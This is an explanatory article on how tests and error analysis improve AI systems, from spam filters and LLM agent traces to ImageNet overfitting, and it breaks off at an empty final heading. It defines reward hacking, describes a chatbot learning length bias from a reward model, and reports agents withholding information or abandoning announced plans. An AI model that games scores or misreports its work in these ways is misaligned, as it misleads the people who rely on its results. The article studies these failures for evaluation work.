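# How errors and feedback improve AI systems, and what happens when the test becomes the target

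## How a test result becomes an improvement

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most current AI systems, including chatbots, are built this way. Developers improve these systems in a feedback loop: they test the system, study its errors, change something and test again. In older engineering fields, theory tells designers a good deal about how a change will turn out, but in AI it often does not. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that testing now makes up for this lack of theory, and has become a main way of improving AI systems as well as judging them. The loop improves whatever the test measures, which may not be what people wanted from the system.

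### Once round the loop

To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails, and people mark each one as spam or not. The developers then divide the emails into three sets. The filter learns from the training set. The developers use the development set, also called the validation set, to score one version after another. They keep the test set out of training and use it to estimate how the filter will do on new mail. Google's *Datasets*, a page of the company's machine learning course, recommends three sets because using only a training set and a test set can lead developers to overfit to the test set. If they adjust the filter after every look at the test score, they will slowly fit it to the quirks of the test emails, even though the filter never trains on them.

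Data set aside for testing cannot be used for training. A common rule of thumb, repeated in the mlr-org handbook, is to train on two thirds of the data and test on the rest. In *Trees Bagging Random Forests and Boosting*, Hastie (2020) split 4,601 emails in almost exactly that ratio, using 3,065 for training and 1,536 for testing.

In the lecture *Error Analysis*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, advises developers to start with a crude spam filter that takes a day at most to build, then study its mistakes to decide what to improve. In Ng's made-up example, the filter misjudges 100 of 500 development emails, so it scores 80%. The developers read those 100 emails and sort them by type. Phishing emails, which try to trick people out of their passwords, account for 53, drug advertisements for 12, advertisements for fake watches and similar goods for 4, and everything else for 31.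 Fixing every error on the watch emails would raise the score only to 80.8%, while doing the same for phishing would raise it to 90.6%. The developers therefore look for features that help identify phishing emails, add them, retrain the filter and score it again.

Developers have to test some changes because reading the errors doesn't show whether they will help. Ng's example is stemming, or treating "discount", "discounts" and "discounter" as one word. It helps with some emails and hurts with others, since a crude stemmer also merges "universe" with "university". The quick way to decide is to run the filter with and without stemming and compare the error rates. Ng supposes that stemming lowers the error from 5% to 3%, so the developers keep it. Ignoring capital letters as well then raises the error to 3.2%, so they drop that change. When they have no more ideas to try, they score the final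 version on the test set.

### What the program does with an error, and what people do

Each turn of this loop contains a faster, automatic loop. A simple spam filter holds a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and converts the sum into a probability that the email is spam. Training requires a loss, a number that is large when the output is badly wrong. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gave the correct label. If the filter gives a spam email a spam probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20, compared with 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

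The training program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this kind of filter, it subtracts the filter's probability from the right answer (1 for spam, 0 for other mail), multiplies the difference by the step size, and adds the result to the weight of every word in the email. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of each word in that email rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07, so the next email like it will score higher. Training makes thousands of these corrections. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, compared with the filter's few thousand weights, but training still adjusts them to reduce a loss.

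When a system takes actions, there may be no correct answer to compare them with. In reinforcement learning, developers instead define a reward, a number that measures how well things went, and the training program makes actions with high rewards more likely. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* describes a Stanford project to fly a model helicopter this way. The designers set the reward to the negative of the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and intended positions, then trained a controller in a simulator to keep that distance small.

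Suppose the controller then flies worse than a human pilot. Ng gives a way to find the fault. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in the air, the simulator is probably at fault. If the human pilot achieves a lower cost than the controller, the learning method has failed to minimise the cost. If the controller's cost is as low as the pilot's or lower, but it still flies worse, the cost function is wrong, because minimising it does not produce good flying. The automatic loop cannot detect this last fault because it measures success only by the cost, so a person has to watch the helicopter fly.

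### How much of a gain is luck

A score on 500 emails is an estimate, and another 500 would have given another number. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a score p on n randomly drawn emails, the usual margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. Intervals built this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, dividing by n gives the variance of an average of n of them, and 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that takes in the middle 95% of a bell curve. At 80% on 500 emails the margin comes to 3.5 points. The filter could really be a 77% filter or an 83% one. A new version that scores 82% has judged ten more emails correctly, and chance could easily do that. Larger tests help slowly: halving the margin takes four times as many emails, and a margin of one point at 80% takes about 6,150.

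If Ng's stemming example used a set of 500 emails, an error rate of 3% would mean 15 mistakes and 3.2% would mean 16, so the verdict against ignoring capitals would rest on one email. The drop from 5% to 3% would mean ten fewer mistakes. The strength of that evidence depends on how many emails the two versions classified differently, because both saw the same emails and those they agree on don't show which version is better. If the new version corrects ten old mistakes and makes no new ones, luck is a poor explanation, since ten coin tosses all fall the same way about once in 500 tries. If it corrects 22 and makes 12 new ones, the net gain is still ten, but 34 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

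In the slides *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux points to a lung cancer classification competition, with at most 1,000 test cases, where the improvements were smaller than the noise. A schizophrenia competition in the same slides had only 120 test cases. At 80% accuracy, its margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

The formula accounts only for chance differences in which emails end up in the test set. It assumes that the test emails are a fair sample of future mail and that the filter was not trained on them. Google's course describes a spam filter that had 99% precision (the share of flagged emails that really are spam) on both its training and test data. This was suspiciously high, and the same spam messages turned out to be in both sets.

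### Fitting the data too well

A spam filter that is flexible enough can learn that any email with a certain sender and seventeen commas is spam, because one such email was. This is overfitting, which means fitting the training or selection data so closely that results on new data get worse. According to Ng's slides, the usual sign is a training error far below the test error, and more training data or fewer features tends to fix it. If both errors are high, the filter is too simple and needs more features. Hastie's slides show another remedy for overfitting, using a decision tree, which sorts emails by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree is first grown until its groups are down to about five training emails, and then the branches that don't improve results on emails held back from the fitting are removed.

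People can overfit to a test set too, when their earlier scores on it guide later choices, such as which version to keep. This is called adaptive overfitting. Varoquaux reports that analysts overfitted the public test set in a contest that offered €10,000 in incentives for predicting autism from brain images. According to Google's course, which recommends collecting new data from time to time, test sets "wear out" with use.

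### The score and the thing itself

Fresh data will not help if the score was the wrong one. Ng's slides compare two spam filters. The first misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail, and Ng calls it unacceptable. The second misses 10% of spam but misclassifies only 0.01% of ordinary mail, and Ng considers it acceptable. If 39% of emails are spam, as in Hastie's training data, the first filter has a total error of 2% and the second 3.9%, so a developer who looked only at total error would ship the wrong one. Course notes from UBC Statistics describe a real filter that let 34 spam messages through and flagged 41 legitimate ones in a test of 1,533 emails. Its 4.9% error rate counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though losing a job offer does more harm than receiving an unwanted watch advertisement.

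Total error is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. So is every benchmark, a shared test set with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Nguyen defends benchmarks on the grounds that nobody can try a system on every possible input, so a representative sample must do. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for everyone to use. The resulting competition still led to most of the field's advances, according to the essay.

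Reward hacking is raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An overfitted filter does worse on fresh emails, so a fresh test exposes it, but a system that exploits a flaw in the scoring rule will keep doing well on fresh tests that use the same rule.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the problem before AI researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank picked the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for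 control purposes". Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway joke, and it rested on limited observation. Goodhart also noticed that authorities like to report that they have met their targets, and may be lenient with anyone who manipulates the figures.

The better-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was also thinking of examination grades. Once everyone expects a student to get an upper second, employers can learn little from the grade about who is good.

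Neither version explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and the remedies differ.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also favors lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, and so gets tall players but misses many of the best. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow bell curves, on average half of any lead over the mean score is noise. Picking the best of twenty spam filters by their scores on a development set inflates the winner's score in the same way. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but a second measure with independent errors, such as a test set, gives a fair estimate of the winner's performance.

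In the *extremal* case, the proxy tracked the goal over the range people had observed, but optimisation pushes beyond that range. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a good guide to storm damage except in the worst storms, when the wind exceeds that limit.

In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated because a third factor affects both, so raising the proxy directly doesn't improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model, which learns to predict human judgments, may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and a chatbot trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better.

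In the *adversarial* case, somebody else has a stake in the score. Spammers who learn that a filter looks for "watches" and "medicine" write "w4tchs" and "med1cine", as in a sample email in Wu's *Advice on Applying ML*. Manheim and Garrabrant also include in this category the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In that case the authorities created the incentive themselves.

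The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of that distribution determines the result. Raising the proxy keeps helping if very large gaps are rare enough. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from the gap, and further optimisation becomes useless (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful (the strong form). A measure can therefore stay useful under considerable optimisation, so Strathern's sentence is too sweeping as a prediction.

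### Where the errors come from

The value of feedback depends heavily on its source. Stored answers, like the labels on the emails, are easy to reuse and the same for everyone, but they become outdated and can leak into training data. Human judgment can assess qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether a reply is clear or kind, but people tend to favor length and flattery. Automatic checks run the system's output, such as computer code, to see whether it works. They can return millions of verdicts, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the check. Consequences in the world, such as a crash or a missed email, are closest to what people care about, but they are often slow to appear, rare and expensive.

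It matters who supplies the errors in such a loop, since a developer who grades its own work gains from a good grade. Speed matters too, because a filter can get a verdict in a second, whereas some faults take months of use to show. The test may also need renewing, though this doesn't always keep progress going. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds even when benchmarks are rebuilt to get harder as models improve. Finally, loops differ in how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. A developer can't let a driverless car learn to brake from a thousand collisions, as it might let a spam filter learn from a thousand lost emails.

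## Error analysis: reading an AI assistant's failures one by one

A spam filter can make only two kinds of mistake, but a system that writes text or fills in forms can make many more. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Ng gives the example of a program that copies details from invoices into a database. It might misread the due date, mistake the payer's address for the biller's or record the wrong currency. Ng's advice to start with a crude version also applies to the test. Developers can't foresee every mistake, so they should read some of the output before they decide what to measure.

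Error analysis means reading, sorting and counting failures, as Ng did with the spam filter. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025), Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies build AI products, calls it the most valuable activity in AI development. He also teaches a course on it with the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, so he has a commercial interest in the method.

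### From notes to counts

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, start with a collection of traces. ("Evals" is short for evaluations.) A trace is the full record of what an AI system did on one task, including the user's messages, any searches the system ran and its final reply. If a product has no users yet, a language model can write the users' messages. For a property company's assistant, Husain listed four kinds of task, four situations and four kinds of customer, which gives 64 combinations, such as an investor who wants a market analysis when no property matches.

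Someone who knows the subject then reads the traces and writes a free-form note on what went wrong in each. They do this before choosing any categories, because a ready-made form steers the reader towards the faults its designer expected. Husain has seen teams celebrate a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks. A free-form note can also record vague unease, such as some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before a ChatGPT update in 2025. If a trace contains several faults, Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note the first, since it may have caused the others.

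Next, the reader groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each. The developers fix the failures in one of the large categories, test the system again and read more traces. They can stop reading when more traces reveal no new kinds of failure and don't change the existing categories. Sometimes the test itself is at fault, as OpenAI found when it audited failed coding tasks.

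Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for apartment leasing. As Husain tells it, the team built a simple page that showed each conversation next to a box for notes, and annotated dozens of conversations. A language model turned the notes into a list of failure types, and the team then labelled each conversation with these types and counted them. Three types made up over 60% of all problems: awkward or forgetful conversation, failure to pass a user on to a human, and trouble with rescheduling. The rescheduling trouble came from dates, and the assistant failed 66% of the time when users wrote things like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now".

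The team sorted the date errors into types, wrote tests for them and used the tests to measure the effect of its changes. The success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. Luck is very unlikely to explain the rise, because even on 20 test conversations it would mean going from about 7 correct to 19. But the figure covers only date handling, on tests the team wrote for faults it had already seen. Husain doesn't report how many more users ended up with a tour.

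### How far a hundred traces go

Husain and Shankar recommend a pool of roughly 100 varied traces. According to a student's notes, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), the number isn't a strict rule, but 10 to 15 traces are too few. Simple probability shows why. If a fault occurs in a share p of all traces, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen traces is

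1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects 5% of traces has a 40% chance of turning up in 10 traces and a 99% chance in 100. A fault that affects one trace in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of turning up in 100. A reader who stops finding new kinds of failure has probably seen the common ones but may have missed rare ones, including serious ones.

Choosing varied traces helps developers find more kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar also suggest annotating 30 traces by hand, then having an AI agent (a language model that acts over many steps with tools, such as search) look through the rest for more failures of the same kinds. Both techniques distort the counts because the sample then contains too many unusual conversations or known faults, so developers who want to know how common a fault is need a random sample.

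### The most a fix can gain

As with the phishing and watch emails, the counts show the most that a fix can gain. In another of Ng's examples, a program that recognises cats is wrong on 10% of pictures, and a colleague who has noticed it mistaking dogs for cats wants to spend months on the problem. Ng would first look through 100 of the misclassified pictures, which takes five to ten minutes. If 5 of them show dogs, a perfect fix would lower the error rate only to 9.5%. If 50 show dogs, it could lower the rate to 5%. In general, if the error rate is e and a category accounts for a share s of the errors, fixing that category completely leaves an error rate of e(1 − s).

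A sample of 100 errors is large enough for this decision. If 5 of the 100 errors involve dogs, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, but even at 11%, fixing all the dog errors would only lower the error rate to 8.9%. The same sample is too small to show whether a category with 20 errors is really bigger than one with 15.

The ceilings for different categories can't be added together, because one picture can belong to several. In Ng's example, 43% of the errors involve big cats such as lions and 61% involve blurry pictures, and a blurry picture of a lion counts towards both. The calculation also leaves out how hard each error is to fix and, like a total error rate, how much harm it does. If an assistant occasionally books two families into the same apartment, that fault may need to be fixed first, even if it accounts for only 1% of the errors.

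### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent's final output may be bad because of something it did much earlier. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, Ng considers a web research agent that writes search queries, runs them, picks the most promising pages and writes a report. When the report is poor, Ng reads the output of every step and compares it with what a person would have produced for that step. If the queries make no sense, the later steps get little useful material, and better instructions for writing the report won't help much. Developers can begin with a single trace and may eventually measure how often each step causes trouble across thousands.

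In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the step to blame for a failure. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

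This is difficult partly because the definition depends on what would have happened if a step had been different, which annotators usually have to guess from the trace. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined some of these failures and found cases where the failure could reasonably be attributed to a different step. It proposes changing the suspected step and rerunning the system to see whether the task then succeeds.

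People also need help reading long traces. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports a study of 20 people in which participants identified the root cause of a coding agent's failure 42% of the time from raw traces and 89% of the time from structured explanations. The exact figures are uncertain with so few participants, but the gap supports Husain's advice to build a good viewer before buying more elaborate tools.

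### A catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents work together. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. Six experts analysed 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours annotating. They produced a taxonomy of 14 defined failure types.

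Such a list is of little use unless different people apply it in the same way. Raw agreement can be a misleading measure of this. If 90% of traces lack a certain fault, a careless reader who never reports it will agree with a careful one 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, as with the careless reader.

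In each of three rounds, three annotators labelled five new traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, but that figure is inflated because they had revised the definitions until they agreed. On systems and tasks not used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79, which is still high.

Cemri and colleagues then had o1, an OpenAI model, label 1,642 traces from seven systems. About 44% of the failures it found were system design problems, such as repeating steps or not recognising that a task was finished. Another 32% were breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or withholding information. The remaining 24% were failures to check the work properly. In one case ChatDev wrote a chess program and confirmed that the code compiled, but never tested it against the rules of chess. These shares are approximate. In a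 comparison with expert labels, o1 missed about a quarter of the faults the experts had marked, and about one in six of the faults it reported were not among theirs.

The researchers used the taxonomy to improve ChatDev. They had noticed that the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions too early, so they rewrote the roles to let only senior agents end them. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate change, they made the system repeat its work until the agent playing the technology chief confirmed that the system had dealt with all the review comments, and the rate rose to 40.6%.

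These gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points amount to three and five more working programs, which chance could explain. Even if the new versions solved everything the old one had, the results would be like three coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in four, or five doing so, which happens one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the same changes gained less than two points. A larger experiment, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions, gives better evidence. Clearer instructions raised another system's score by about five points with both models tested. Splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it by a similar amount with one model, but by less than one point with the other, which could have been chance. The taxonomy helped the researchers find faults, but they still had to test each remedy.

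### Criteria that change during grading

So far, the person reading the outputs has seemed to recognize a failure on sight. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they graded a model's output. In most cases, the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, while a program wrote automatic checks intended to match their grades.

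Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted the ones they had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two others first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns.

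This is why developers cannot write the whole test in advance. The rule "no hashtags" doesn't specify what should happen when a tweet contains #Nike and the model returns "Nike". One participant wanted the name left out, while another wanted to keep it without the symbol. The program gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades. Neither had to settle the question until such an output appeared, and a later version of the system may produce outputs that raise new questions.

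If a grader relaxes a criterion from "all" to "most", the pass rate rises although the system is no better. Developers therefore need to regrade the old outputs under the new criteria before they compare versions. One participant did the opposite, twice giving an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study involved only nine people for about an hour each, so it can't show how common such behaviour is at work. But Husain describes a similar case at the software company Honeycomb. Phillip Carter was reviewing an assistant that writes database queries when he realised that he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently.

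Husain and Shankar prefer to have a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", make these decisions. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also builds that person's blind spots into the test. If a second person labels some of the traces without seeing the expert's labels, their disagreements will show which criteria are unclear or personal.

### Letting a language model do the reading

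Reading traces is slow, so developers often use a language model as a grader. They need to check it for false passes (bad answers it accepts) and false fails (good answers it rejects). Usually, an expert marks a set of outputs as pass or fail, with reasons, and the developers then run the grader on the same outputs and study the disagreements. Husain reports that the grader at Honeycomb needed three rounds of changes before it agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. By then, the developers have fitted the grader to the expert's labels, so they need new ones for a final check.

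Current models can label failures from a fixed list of faults about as consistently as people do. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a model agreed with human annotators on 88.0% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%. However, the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.54 and 0.47, so the human labels were themselves not very reliable. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) automated the routine labels for what an agent was doing at each turn, and these matched the human consensus in 188 of 200 cases, but one of the authors still classified the 67 failed traces.

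Language models can also draw up the list of failure types. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models write notes on traces and group them into categories until few new categories appeared. On three benchmarks, the resulting lists covered between 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had found. They also included some that the experts' lists lacked, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. Another model judged the matches, and all the models may share blind spots, so the researchers advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

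Some evidence suggests that these lists help. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) generated a separate taxonomy for each system from its own traces. The taxonomies for six fields shared on average only 14% of their entries, which supports Husain's view that teams should derive categories from their own data. A coding agent solved 70% of a small set of tasks when it checked its work against its own taxonomy, and 60% when it wrote free-form criticism of its failures. It solved 68% with the 14 failure types from the 2025 study, so most of the benefit came from having a list at all.

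Models are much worse at finding the step that caused a failure. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025 found it 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on traces from the same collection. These models found the step in 43% to 52% of short traces, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which average 29. Some of these misses may be defensible, given how unsure the human annotators were.

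Other tests of this skill have flaws that can make a model look better than it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on one benchmark, blaming every agent in the system scored as well as GPT-4.1 by the usual measure, but 19 points lower by a stricter measure that required exactly the right set of agents.

Many researchers now combine the two approaches by having a model draft the labels and people correct them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this method on 1,794 coding traces with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts and two people made the final decisions. Their agreement on the main labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but this may partly reflect both people accepting the same mistakes, since they had seen the same draft. Husain and Shankar guard against this by having a person annotate the first 30 traces before seeing any of the model's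 suggestions.

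## ImageNet: what repeated testing on the same images did

A company can learn a lot from its own assistant's failures, but finding out whether a rival's assistant is better requires running both on the same test. AI researchers adopted shared tests in the 1980s, largely because a funder wanted them.

### A test to satisfy the funders

By the mid-1980s, American agencies had become reluctant to pay for AI research. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, blame researchers' habit of announcing at the end of each grant that they had solved the problems in their last proposal, then asking for money to attack something harder. When Church was working on a paper, published in 1988, about labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues told him the field had already solved this and all the other problems of grammar.

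Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, found a way to restart funding. In a speech recognition programme that began in 1986, he had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared recordings, and judged progress by how well systems recognised them. One resulting dataset, TIMIT, has recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, with separate training and test sets. Church later called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof" (quoted in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 2023). Funders could watch the scores from year to year instead of relying on researchers' promises. The researchers at first objected to two official tests a year, but ended up testing their own systems every hour.

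This arrangement, in which competing teams work on the same task with the same data and scoring rule, became known as the common task method. Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that it is one of three practices behind machine learning's rapid progress, along with sharing data and sharing code that anyone can rerun. With all three, a researcher can repeat a rival's experiment within minutes, change something and post a new score.

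Donoho supports the argument with cases where one practice is missing. Medical researchers often can't share patients' records, so their results are hard to compare. Scientists who publish data and code without a set task have no score to compete over. The Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for better predictions of film ratings, had a task and shared data, but entrants could keep their code private.

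These comparisons are inconclusive because machine learning also had far more money and computing power than before. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived. But the Netflix Prize shows one way competition helps. Researchers had proposed a technique called matrix factorisation for recommending films as early as 1998, but nobody knew that it beat the usual methods until it did so on the Netflix leaderboard.

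### A million pictures and one list of results

ImageNet, first released in 2009, did for image recognition what Wayne's recordings had done for speech. Its creators took nouns from a dictionary-like database as categories and searched the web for matching pictures. They then paid about 49,000 workers from 167 countries to confirm that each picture matched its category, using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories and more than a million training pictures.

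The competition's main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which a program's five best guesses did not include the correct category. The winners' error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, cut it to about 15%, while the next best team was at 26%. Most of the field then switched to neural networks. The winning error rate fell to 11% in 2013 and 7% in 2014, and by 2018 the best model was at 4%. One person who had practised on the categories had an error rate of about 5%.

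The organisers kept the labels of the official test set secret, but most researchers developed and compared their models on 50,000 other pictures whose labels were public. In practice, researchers used these as the test set for years. Duda and Hart's textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973) had called this "training on the testing data", and warned that it often escapes notice until someone collects new samples.

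### When many tries are safe, and when they aren't

Testing a large number of models on the same pictures isn't dangerous in itself. Suppose researchers fix k models before anyone scores them on n pictures. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the score is wrong by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models has such an error is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

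ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 50,000 pictures, a million models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.3 percentage points, so there is at least a 95% chance that all million scores are within 1.3 points of their true values. For one model, ε is 0.6 points. Testing a million models only about doubles the possible error because k is inside a logarithm.

The formula no longer applies once earlier scores influence later models. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and an attacker who never looks at the questions submits 1,000 lists of random answers. About half of the lists score above 50% by luck, by an average of 0.6 points. The attacker keeps these 500 and takes their majority answer to each question. Each list is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any hidden label, and combining them adds up these small advantages, so the majority answers score about 61%. On new questions, the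 same method would score 50%. For 1,000 fixed models the formula allows an error of 3.6 points, but here the error is about 11 points.

In this attack the inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), so more submissions increase it and a larger test set reduces it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran such an attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle shows a public leaderboard based on some of the hidden labels and uses the rest to choose the winner. The public scores quickly became unreliable as the number of submissions grew. In a simulation of one Kaggle contest, the $3 million Heritage Health Prize, about 700 submissions lifted an entry from around 150th place to about 6th on the public leaderboard without making it any better at the contest's task of making predictions about patients.

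### The Ladder

The attacker needs to see small differences between scores, which Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, hides. It reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by some margin, such as three points. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. On the 4,000-question test, a random list would have to score almost four standard deviations above average to clear that margin, so the attacker can hardly ever tell which lists to keep.

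The proof that this works is a counting argument. If every announced improvement is at least three points, there can be only about 33 of them between 0% and 100%, however many models the entrant submits. This limits how many different sequences of announcements the entrant could see, and therefore how many different models the entrant could build in response. Blum and Hardt apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of these possible models at once. The guaranteed error turns out to be of the order of

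(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on the size of the test set from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. The protection is weaker if entrants cheat by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the organiser then needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

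ImageNet researchers had no such algorithm, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest that the researchers may have behaved as if they had one. Researchers tend to publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record, so the rest of the field doesn't learn about small differences between the other models.

This can be only part of the explanation. For 50,000 pictures and a million models, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 11 points, even with the best choice of margin. That margin would be three or four points, but researchers published much smaller gains. They could also see exact scores for their own unpublished models, because the labels were public. The theory therefore did not rule out serious overfitting on ImageNet, and checking for it required new pictures.

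### Old models, new pictures

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original process as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and assembled 10,000 new test pictures. They also made 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten categories of very small images. They ran existing models on both sets.

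Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could explain only about one point of this. The top-5 accuracy of the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the 2013 winner, which amounts to five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these results for a single best guess show:

| Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Old rank | New rank |
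|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have suffered most, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. In an extreme case, results on the new pictures would have stopped improving while results on the old ones kept rising. Instead, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

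new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

An extra point on the old pictures was therefore worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 it was worth about 1.7.

The slopes look less impressive if we count errors instead of correct answers. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much older model's roughly doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. But the newer model made far fewer errors on both sets, so years of tuning on the old images had produced real improvement.

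### Why the scores fell

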